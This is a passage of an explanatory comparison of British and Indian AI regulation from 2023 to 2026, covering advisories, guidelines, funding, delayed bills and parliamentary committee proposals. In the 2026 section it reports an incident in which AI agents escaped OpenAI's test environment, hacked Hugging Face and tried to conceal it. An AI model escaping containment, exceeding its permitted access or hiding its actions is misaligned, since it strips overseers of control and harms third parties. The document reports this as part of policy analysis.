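# How the United Kingdom and India Regulate and Govern AI: A Comparison for Bilateral Cooperation

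## First approaches, 2023 to mid-2024: British principles, Indian advisories and the IndiaAI Mission

The United Kingdom and India both govern artificial intelligence (AI) without a general AI law. Each relies on statutes passed for other purposes, such as data protection, equality or online content, and has added advice, funding and new institutions. The two governments also work together on AI, and since July 2024 they have done so under an agreement called the Technology Security Initiative. Anyone planning joint work needs to know what each government asks of companies and what legal force those requests have.

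From March 2023 to mid-2024, the British and Indian approaches differed considerably. The British government published a policy for its regulators to carry out. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent advisories to technology companies and replaced one of these advisories after two weeks, while the Indian cabinet put public money into computing power.

### Statutes, rules and advice

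A statute is a law passed by a parliament. In India, a rule is a law that a ministry makes under a power given by a statute, and it cannot go beyond that power. Guidance is a public body's explanation of how to comply with the law, and a company that departs from it does not in itself break the law by doing so. An advisory is a letter in which MeitY tells online companies how it interprets their existing duties. A British white paper is a document in which the government sets out its policy, and it has no legal force.

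The legal term "intermediary" is central to most of India's approach in this period. The Information Technology Act 2000 defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for another person, or provides a service concerning those records, according to *Analysis*, a law firm's commentary on the MeitY letters (Tripathy, 2024). The definition covers social networks, search engines, internet providers and online marketplaces. Intermediaries are normally not liable for what their users post, a protection known as safe harbour. They keep it only if they carry out the "due diligence" required by rules that the government made under the Act in 2021. Among other things, they must tell users that they may not post certain kinds of material, including misinformation and impersonation.

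This scheme suits a social network better than a chatbot, because a chatbot composes its answers and does not merely carry someone else's words. Tripathy nonetheless counts ChatGPT as an intermediary. A developer that only supplies its model to other firms falls outside the definition, but Tripathy expects the duties to reach it through its contracts.

A government can regulate AI by use, so that duties depend on what someone does with a system, or by model, so that duties fall on the developer whatever customers later do. British ministers chose to regulate by use. They pointed out that a chatbot answering customers of an online clothes shop carries different risks from a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis, and argued that it would be wrong to apply the same rules to both.

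### The British white paper

Ministers made that argument in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that they presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It contains five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing risks throughout a system's life.
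- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should know when and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision where appropriate.

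The government left existing regulators to apply these principles, each in its own field. It argued that these bodies already knew their sectors, and that a new AI regulator cutting across them would cause confusion and conflict. It also held off on a new law, because ministers feared that rigid requirements would burden businesses and quickly become outdated, and they wanted evidence from practice first.

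Some regulators replied that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. The government said it might later legislate to require regulators to have "due regard" to them. A regulator under that duty would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. Ministers would drop the proposed duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary approach worked.

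To coordinate the scheme, the UK government promised a set of central functions, which it would at first run itself. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that fell between regulators' remits, scan for new developments and monitor whether the framework worked. They would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, advise businesses and the public, support a "sandbox" in which firms could test products with several regulators available to help, and track how well British policy fitted with other countries' rules.

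Lending shows how a principle was meant to affect a firm. One of the white paper's illustrative risks is that a bank scores loan applicants with an AI tool whose developer trained it on incomplete or biased data, and so offers people different terms according to race or gender. The fairness principle guides regulators and places no duty on the bank itself. At least three regulators are relevant here: the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises lenders; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. In a worked case about a fictional insurer, the government expected these three to write joint guidance for insurance and consumer finance, and suggested adding template risk assessments and pointing firms to technical standards on bias. The bank would then check its tool against the guidance, keep records and give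 rejected applicants a way to object.

If the bank ignored all this and discriminated, a regulator could penalise it only under the Equality Act, data protection law or the Financial Conduct Authority's own rulebook, not for breaching the fairness principle itself. The government stated that its framework would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on existing ones. The white paper offered the bank only clarity about its existing duties, and that depended on three separate bodies finding the time and staff to write the guidance. The government acknowledged that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise.

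### When Britain would impose binding duties

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper of the same title, partly addressed that weakness. Ministers offered £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills and asked several regulators to publish their plans by 30 April 2024. The response also raised a harder question about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models.

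In another fictional case, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's general-purpose model. That model learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is the party least able to find or correct the fault. Hospitals and banks, which have different regulators, may also be using the same flawed model. The UK government concluded that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that regulating AI by its use might miss significant risks.

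For the time being it relied on voluntary measures. Seven frontier companies had published safety policies before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and leading companies had pledged to give the new AI Safety Institute, a testing body with no regulatory powers, priority access to their models. Ministers said that they would consider going further under these conditions:

1. Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
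2. The government had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. It was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
5. It was confident that compulsory measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

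Together, the conditions set a high bar. Even with proof that a company had broken its voluntary promises, ministers would have needed confidence that a law would work better. They attached no measurements or dates to the conditions, and they would judge for themselves whether the conditions were met.

Yet the same ministers wrote that every country would ultimately need legislation. They questioned how long voluntary promises could last, because competition between companies was intense, commercial incentives might not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements would be much harder to run with more frontier developers. The law they sketched would cover only the few developers above a threshold, which officials could set by combining the computing power used to train a model with tests of its abilities in risky areas. Those developers might have to disclose information about their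 training data, manage risks and follow rules on corporate governance. By early 2024 Britain had a fairly developed argument for regulating frontier AI at the level of the model, but had decided not to act on it yet.

### The MeitY advisories

India's government began with a narrower problem, deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. In an advisory announced on 7 November 2023, MeitY told platforms to remove a deepfake within 36 hours of a report and warned that they could lose their safe harbour if they failed to act. On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes, and the ministry then held two meetings with industry and others. Fintech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* gives the minister's account of these events and of the advisory that followed on 26 December.

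Both letters stayed close to existing law. In the second, MeitY reminded intermediaries of the kinds of content the 2021 rules prohibit and told them to make sure their users knew. The government later told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's Parliament, that a company that failed to follow the due diligence described in the letter would breach the rules themselves.

Shortly before India issued a new AI advisory on 1 March 2024, a journalist had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Modi was a fascist, and the answer angered ministers. A general election was also weeks away. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the advisory to both events and describes a government increasing its scrutiny of foreign technology companies.

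MeitY's 2024 letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000*, covered AI models, software and algorithms of every kind. Platforms had to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before releasing "under-testing / unreliable" ones to users in India, and had to label them with a warning that the output might be wrong. They were also to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to elections, and to mark synthetic media with permanent identifiers that could be used to trace its creator. MeitY asked for compliance "with immediate effect" and a report within 15 days.

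Lawyers objected first to the legal basis. The letter cites no provision that allows the ministry to license AI models, and Tripathy found none in the Act, so the permission clause was arguably an overreach. The clause was also nearly unworkable. India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was no longer "under-tested", and "unreliable" could describe every model, since even the most widely used ones make errors. MeitY had not explained how to apply for permission or what information to send.

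Start-ups faced a worse prospect than Google did. A small company that updates its model every few weeks would have had to stop each time and wait for an answer that officials had no duty to give. IPRMENTLAW reported that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the letter a "bad move by India".

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state responsible, replied on social media that the advisory applied only to significant platforms. The 2021 rules define a "significant" social media intermediary as one with five million registered users in India, so this limit would have spared nearly every start-up. But the letter addresses "all intermediaries / platforms" and, as Tripathy observed, a minister's post has no statutory effect. A cautious company's lawyer would therefore have had to follow the letter. The distribution list was consistent with the minister's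 reading. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) names eight recipients, among them Facebook, WhatsApp, Google (for Gemini), Microsoft (for OpenAI) and the Indian network ShareChat.

On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that it did so because of industry's concerns. Under the new text, as quoted by Nordot, under-tested models "should be made available to users in India only after appropriately labelling" their possible unreliability. Lexplosion confirms that the ministry dropped the requirements to obtain permission and submit a status report. Comparing the 1 March text with JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* shows that the ministry kept most of the other obligations and widened some of them.

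| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Status report to MeitY | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Pop-up telling users that output may be wrong | Suggested | Kept, with equivalent methods allowed |
| Bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Platforms to prevent them | Kept |
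| Telling users the consequences of unlawful content | Yes | Kept |
| Meaning of unlawful content | Content contrary to the 2021 rules or the Act | Content contrary to any law in force |
| Identifiers on synthetic media | Leading back to the service, the user or the first creator | Also leading to anyone who later alters the content |

The 1 March text already covered all platforms. JSA, an Indian law firm, says the new letter extended the duties from large platforms to all of them, but this is true only by comparison with the minister's posts.

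The replacement advisory removed the most disputed clause but remained vague, because MeitY still had not defined "unreliable" or described an acceptable label. The duty to prevent bias is especially hard to meet in Indian languages. Tripathy notes that most of them give nouns a grammatical gender, so a model may produce gendered text where a user expects neutral text, and a check designed for English will not work. Identifiers that trace content to a person are also burdensome, and WhatsApp had already struggled with an earlier demand to trace the origin of messages.

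Advisories are not binding rules in Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out. But much of the 15 March letter explains how MeitY interprets the 2021 rules, which are binding. A platform that disregards the letter may therefore break those rules and put its safe harbour at risk. The ministry continued to use the letter in this way. Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms* describes a later advisory that cites it alongside the December 2023 advisory.

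British guidance gets its force from existing law in much the same way, as the lending case shows. In practice, the two countries differed in who issued the guidance and how quickly. A British bank would wait for several regulators to agree on a text after a 12-week public consultation. In India, a single ministry sent platforms a demand without warning, effective that day, and withdrew the central part two weeks later.

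### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, between the two March letters. The five-year programme has a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees. A crore is ten million, so this was about £1 billion at the time. The mission has seven pillars: computing capacity, an innovation centre to develop Indian models, a platform for datasets, applications for public needs, skills, finance for start-ups, and "Safe and Trusted AI". Computing received 4,563 crore rupees, or 44 percent of the total. Safe and Trusted AI, under which the IndiaAI Safety Institute later began, received about 20 crore, or 0.2 percent.

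The mission provides this computing power through cloud companies rather than by running a national supercomputer. It invites the companies to bid an hourly price for each type of AI processor, then asks the other bidders to match the lowest price. Those that agree join a panel of suppliers. Start-ups, universities, researchers, students and public bodies then apply for processor time through an online portal. The mission reviews each application and pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill.

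The cabinet's target was at least 10,000 processors. By the end of 2025 the government counted more than 38,000 on offer, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees (some 55 pence) an hour, but this figure does not show how many were in use. Spending began slowly. The government budgeted 551.75 crore rupees for the mission in the financial year 2024–25, later cut that estimate to 173 crore, and budgeted 2,000 crore for 2025–26. Even if the mission had spent the full 2,173 crore, it would have used only about a fifth of its money in two years.

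A government that pays for computing can choose which developers to support, an influence it does not get from advising regulators. In April 2025, for example, the Indian government selected Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, to build a large language model for Indian languages and allotted it 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors. A funder can write conditions into such an agreement, such as testing or reporting requirements, without a statute or any argument about what the Information Technology Act permits, although a company can avoid them by declining the subsidy.

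However, the funding gives the ministry influence only over companies that want it. Google and OpenAI do not need Indian subsidies to train their models, and a Google product prompted the 1 March letter. Funding also gives the ministry a conflict of interest. MeitY runs the mission, so it wants Indian models to succeed. If the permission clause had survived, MeitY would also have decided whether those models were reliable enough to release.

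The UK government said it had also committed more than £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023, more than the budget of the whole Indian mission. But ministers had expressly left access to computing out of the white paper's framework, so the money gave British regulators no leverage over the firms they were supposed to guide.

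## Mid-2024 to 2025: Britain postpones its AI bill and India publishes guidelines

The Labour Party won the British general election of 4 July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The outgoing Conservatives had set conditions for such a law but judged it too early to pass one. A law now looked likely, but the government had not published a bill by the end of 2025. India's government, which had promised no AI law, spent much of the same period turning a consultation draft into national guidelines that have no legal force.

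### The British bill

King Charles III read out the new government's programme on 17 July 2024. Euronews (2024) reported that many had predicted an AI bill, but the King said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the name of a bill in brackets after the promise on employment rights but not after the sentence on AI.

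The briefing notes gave no details either, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, 2024). The three lawyers looked instead to a proposal that Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, had made in February 2024. Companies would have to tell the government if they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability. They would also have to run safety tests under independent oversight and share the test data.

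The bill that ministers then worked on was apparently short. In The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), Labour sources described a plan to make companies hand over large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for testing by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which was given that name in February 2025. Leading companies had already pledged to give the institute access, so the main change would have been to make that access a legal requirement. The government published no draft, so outsiders could not tell which models the bill would cover, whether testing would come before release, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

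It is unclear how far the draft had got. One source said a version had existed for months, while another said there were "no hard proposals". In December 2024 Kyle gave a parliamentary committee the impression that the bill was well advanced. Two months later Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told MPs that there was no bill at that point.

The sources blamed the delay on Donald Trump's election as US president. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and in February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration, which 66 other countries endorsed. British ministers also feared that regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies. These concerns largely overlapped, because the bill's obvious targets, such as OpenAI, were American. Officially,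 the government said only that it was refining its proposals and would consult the public.

In a separate dispute over copyright, ministers wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned against the plan. The House of Lords tried to use a data bill to make companies disclose which works they had used, but ministers said it was the wrong place to settle the matter. In June 2025 The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) reported that Kyle would address safety and copyright in one bill in the next parliamentary session, which might not begin until May 2026.

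This helped ministers get the data bill through. The bill became law on 19 June with very little about AI and copyright, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2025) explains, and gave the government nine months to report on the options. But the plan also tied a testing duty for a few developers to a dispute involving the whole creative sector. Ministers could hardly settle the copyright clauses before their report was due in March 2026, so the testing clauses would have to wait too.

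While the government delayed its bill, the British public supported giving it power to intervene. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88 percent of respondents thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. In October 2025, Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025) still described the comprehensive bill as a plan.

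### From the January draft to the November guidelines

India's guidelines began with an advisory group that the government set up in November 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, headed the subcommittee that wrote the first draft, according to USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY published this draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a drafting committee to review them. Three people who had worked on the draft helped to judge the objections to it, because Ravindran also chaired this committee and two other subcommittee members, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, sat on it.

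The draft's principles came largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) criticised several of them, including "do no harm", as broad and undefined. The new committee replaced the draft's principles with seven that a panel of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had written for the financial sector in August 2025. Privacy, one of the draft's principles, is not among the seven, though it remains in the advice to companies. The seven include "innovation over restraint" in place of the draft's "inclusive & sustainable innovation".

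The final guidelines changed the draft's institutions and mechanisms less than its principles. The draft contained a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, and the final text has a permanent AI Governance Group with a similar job. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) also traces the incident database, the voluntary commitments and the phased timetable to the January draft. LexisNexis' news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls the final text a "significantly changed revision", which is fair for the principles but too strong for the rest.

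### Seven sutras and five British principles

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025, calls its principles "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short, memorable rules. The table lists them beside those of the British white paper.

| Sutra | Meaning in the guidelines | Nearest British principle |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | People will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology, its makers, its supervisors and its users | None |
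| People First | Humans should have final control as far as possible, and systems should reflect the values of the people they serve | None |
| Innovation over Restraint | Governance should encourage adoption, and responsible innovation should normally come before caution | None |
| Fairness and Equity | Systems should not discriminate, including against marginalised communities | Fairness |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers should remain visible, with duties that depend on function, risk and due diligence | Accountability and governance |
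| Understandable by Design | Users and regulators should get clear explanations, where technically feasible | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems should detect anomalies and give early warnings, and developers should save resources | Safety, security and robustness |

India's guidelines have no separate sutra for contestability, the fifth British principle. The committee tells companies to set up complaints procedures, but a right to complain to a company is weaker than a route for challenging its decision.

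The third sutra, "Innovation over restraint", is the most distinctive because it is addressed to regulators. The British government also called its approach "pro-innovation", but its five principles concern how AI systems and the people responsible for them should behave. The sutra reads in full: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, it applies only when the two options are otherwise equal, which is rare. It could also be read as a general presumption in favour of innovation. If a hospital wanted to use a diagnostic tool that nobody had tested on rural patients, a cautious regulator would ask for the test first, while a regulator who applied the presumption would let the hospital go ahead until someone found evidence of harm. The committee's other advice supports this broader reading, because the committee advises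 regulators to give priority to "real and present harm", choose the least burdensome instrument that works, and avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary.

With that last piece of advice, the committee also rejected the kind of permission clause that MeitY briefly imposed in March 2024. It chose to govern AI's applications through sectoral regulators and not to regulate the underlying technology, as the 2023 British white paper had proposed. India thus adopted Britain's original approach after a new British government had promised to go beyond it.

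### Recommendations, timetable and advice to companies

The committee grouped its recommendations into six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions.

The committee's recommendations on infrastructure and capacity building extend the work of the IndiaAI Mission. The committee wants wider access to processors and data, including standard datasets for checking whether a system treats Indian users fairly. It suggests tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI, and training for officials who buy AI systems and police who investigate AI-enabled crimes. It also calls for an urgent review of existing laws. For example, India restricts prenatal diagnosis to prevent sex selection, and the committee warns that someone could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that reads radiology images.

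To reduce risk, the committee relies on voluntary codes and on what it calls a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build a legal requirement into the system itself. Its main example is a data-sharing scheme from Indian finance that uses digital consent tokens to record a person's permission. A version for AI training could make developers' use of personal data easier to audit. The committee concedes that such privacy tools can reduce a model's performance, and that controls on training data do little to control how people use the finished model.

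The guidelines also list loss of control over AI systems among the main risks, along with malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic disruption and threats to national security. To address loss of control, the committee proposes human review of critical decisions, or automatic circuit breakers where events move too fast for people, as in algorithmic trading. It does not propose the British bill's central idea, a requirement that developers submit their models for testing.

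The action plan has three stages and almost no dates. In the short term, the government should set up the new bodies, develop an Indian method of classifying risks, look for gaps in the law and clarify liability. Common standards, a working incident database, legal amendments and regulatory sandboxes come in the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks come last. The only specific period is for the measures to hold companies to their voluntary commitments. MeitY "may publish a schedule" for these covering the next 9 to 12 months. AZB & Partners told clients that the ministry will publish one, which is firmer than the original wording.

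Companies that develop or deploy AI in India receive this advice:

- Comply with Indian law, and show regulators that they comply when asked.
- Adopt voluntary principles, codes and standards.
- Give people a way to report harm, and resolve complaints within a reasonable time.
- Publish reports on the risks to people in India, or send sensitive reports to regulators in confidence.
- Explore technical tools for privacy, auditing and the detection of bias.

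In return, the committee suggests offering access to sandboxes, government certificates or ratings, technical help and venture capital. These rewards would be more useful to Indian start-ups than to large foreign developers.

### Incidents, liability and existing law

Regulators and other authorised bodies could run local databases that feed into the proposed national incident database in a common format. Companies, public bodies and individuals could all report incidents, and the committee wants companies to be able to do so without the threat of penalties. For example, a bank whose lending model had wrongly rejected a group of applicants might file a confidential report with a database run by the Reserve Bank, and officials would study it together with similar cases. The applicants' complaints would go through a separate channel.

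This arrangement would encourage candour, but it leaves each company to decide whether to report. By contrast, directions from 2022 require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national response agency, within six hours. If criminals broke into the bank's AI system, the bank would have to report the breach, but it could keep quiet about the biased rejections. Voluntary reporting also complicates later regulation, because the committee wants India's risk framework to rest on evidence of actual harm, and companies would hold much of that evidence.

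The committee favours a graded liability system, in which a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. If a recruitment tool were biased, the developer of the underlying model, the supplier of the tool and the employer could each bear a share of the liability, whereas British equality law usually holds the employer liable. But the committee did not specify the shares, and India would need to amend its statutes before a court could apply them.

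The guidelines also cast doubt on the legal basis of MeitY's earlier advisories. An intermediary has safe harbour under the Information Technology Act only if it does not initiate a transmission, select its recipient or modify its content. The committee concluded that this immunity would apparently not cover many systems that generate or modify content. AZB & Partners go further and argue that most AI developers are not intermediaries. If so, the due diligence rules for intermediaries do not bind a chatbot's developer, and the developer has no safe harbour to lose. The committee asked for an amendment to the Act to settle the question.

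Until then, it relies on existing laws. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover impersonation by deepfake, the Consumer Protection Act covers misleading claims about AI products, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers the use of personal data without consent. The data protection act was not yet in force when the committee wrote, because the government had not issued the necessary rules. For discrimination in hiring, the guidelines cite separate statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and disadvantaged castes and tribes. They cite no general equality law like the British Equality Act, so an Indian applicant's protection depends much more on which group they belong to.

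Copyright has delayed India too. The committee favoured an exception that would let developers mine text and data for training, with protection for copyright holders. It left the details to another committee, which the industry department had set up in April 2025. That committee finished a first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the second had not appeared by October 2026.

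### The AI Governance Group and its expert committee

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and its members would include the home and foreign ministries as well as regulators such as the Reserve Bank, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board. The group would set overall policy, issue guidelines and study gaps in the law, while each regulator continued to enforce the rules in its own sector. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee, with specialists in engineering, law, public administration and national security, would brief the group on new capabilities and risks.

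MeitY created both bodies on 13 April 2026, but changed the design. Its order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), makes the electronics and IT minister the chair and the scientific adviser an ordinary member. The chief economic adviser and the top official for economic affairs have seats, but the home and foreign ministries do not. The order repeats the tasks in the guidelines and adds three on employment and deployment, including sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" by how ready the country is for them.

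The order also excludes every regulator from the group. Nadkarni writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that this has raised doubts about the arrangement. Regulators handle enforcement, so the group must now coordinate bodies that are not among its members.

The expert committee is also narrower than the proposal. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists two academics, one of them Ravindran, and representatives of three industry associations, with MeitY's secretary, its most senior official, as chair. It lists no civil-society organisations. The secretary also convenes the group that the committee advises, so MeitY leads both bodies as well as the IndiaAI Mission.

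### The dispute over voluntary measures

Amlan Mohanty, a member of the drafting committee, defended the guidelines to DW by comparing them with the European Union's AI Act. He argued that strict duties based on risk categories constrain developers, while self-regulation gives them more freedom to innovate. The committee argues more carefully that voluntary codes can change as quickly as the technology, and that experience with them can show regulators which duties are worth making compulsory.

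The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, had asked MeitY for enforceable rights instead. In The Wire, it connected the guidelines to the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and privacy. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* welcomes the stated values but warns that "innovation over restraint" could hollow out the safeguards behind them. In *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha is harsher and argues that the guidelines achieve little beyond letting the government show that it had a framework in time for its February 2026 AI summit.

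Defenders can reply that the statutes behind the guidelines are binding. Indian courts have used existing law against deepfakes, and in April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred the use of AI tools to exploit the actor Allu Arjun's image and voice. Critics want audits and disclosure duties to protect people who, unlike a film star, may not know about the harm or be able to afford a lawyer. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software rejected the application.

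The committee also replied that voluntary measures may become mandatory "as the industry matures", but it did not say how to judge when the industry has matured. The British conditions of 2024 were vague too, but companies could at least tell from them that failure to carry out voluntary measures would count in favour of a law.

In December 2025 the Indian government confirmed that it was in no hurry to pass an AI law. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, said in The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) that he was inclined to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to". Three days later the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, one covering all sectors, at this stage. The title of the official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted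 deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), is hard to defend, because non-binding guidelines cannot forbid anything, and the release itself confirms that they create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Any real limits on high-risk AI come from older laws and the regulators who enforce them. By July 2026, according to Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026), Krishnan was saying that India might need a dedicated law.

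## 2026: both governments move towards binding rules

By the time Krishnan raised the possibility of a dedicated Indian law, Britain's comprehensive AI bill was no longer in the government's legislative programme, set out in the King's Speech of May 2026. Both governments still moved towards binding rules that year by adding to legislation on other subjects. India amended its rules for online platforms in February, and British ministers added an AI clause to a cyber security bill in October.

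The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also gives British ministers a smaller power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by mid-October, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

Several incidents in the summer made the lack of a frontier AI law harder to defend. Rough describes one in which AI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them internally, reached the internet, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to conceal it. The British policy of regulating AI by its use does little in such a case, because the developer had not yet put the system to any use that a sectoral regulator supervises.

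### Two committees ask for new law

Parliamentary committees in Britain can recommend a law but cannot make one. Two of them did so within ten weeks, starting from different problems.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, began with the people AI systems harm. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, and tools that flag workers for discipline without good reason. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, argues that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault. Ministers had recognised the same problem in 2024 in their example of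 a fictional accountancy firm.

The committee's proposed AI bill would grade duties by risk, as Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out:

- Low-risk systems would face fewer and lighter requirements.
- Everyone in the supply chain would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, according to their role and the gravity of the risk.
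- Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance.
- Parliament would ban certain uses outright after a public consultation. Candidates include subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling.
- A single statutory body would watch over AI, write codes of practice and punish breaches.

This is much closer to the European Union's AI Act than to the 2023 white paper, which had rejected a new AI regulator. The approval requirement also resembles MeitY's short-lived permission clause of March 2024. A British act would give the requirement the statutory basis that MeitY's clause lacked, but Parliament would still have to define "high-risk" precisely enough for companies to know whether they need to apply.

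The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons concentrated on the developers of frontier models. In Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, it identified ten gaps in the British framework:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. It has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
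3. Developers' safety claims lack independent verification.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
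9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The fourth gap corresponds to the summer's incidents, to which a law covering only released products would not have applied. The eighth matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies of a model. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the seventh had already attracted attention in the House of Lords, where peers wanted a "kill switch" for powerful systems used in the country.

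Both committees stress that the AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. The business committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the company and the public testers disagree about its safety. The government could also lose the access it has. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, that the government had spent the past few weeks working with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The effort succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others.

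A statute would not be enough on its own, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the business committee acknowledges that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore recommends combining five approaches: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. If a foreign developer refused to hand over a model, the government's practical sanction would be to restrict the company's business in Britain, which would also deprive British customers of the product.

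### An AI clause in a cyber security bill

Ministers chose a narrower route through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of organisations that run essential services, such as energy, water and health. The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). At that point, it did not specifically address frontier AI. In his October statement, Narayan said that the government was considering how the bill could protect against AI cyber attacks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting. The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October.

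The amendment builds on a category already in the bill, the critical supplier. Under the bill as introduced, a sector's regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if four conditions hold:

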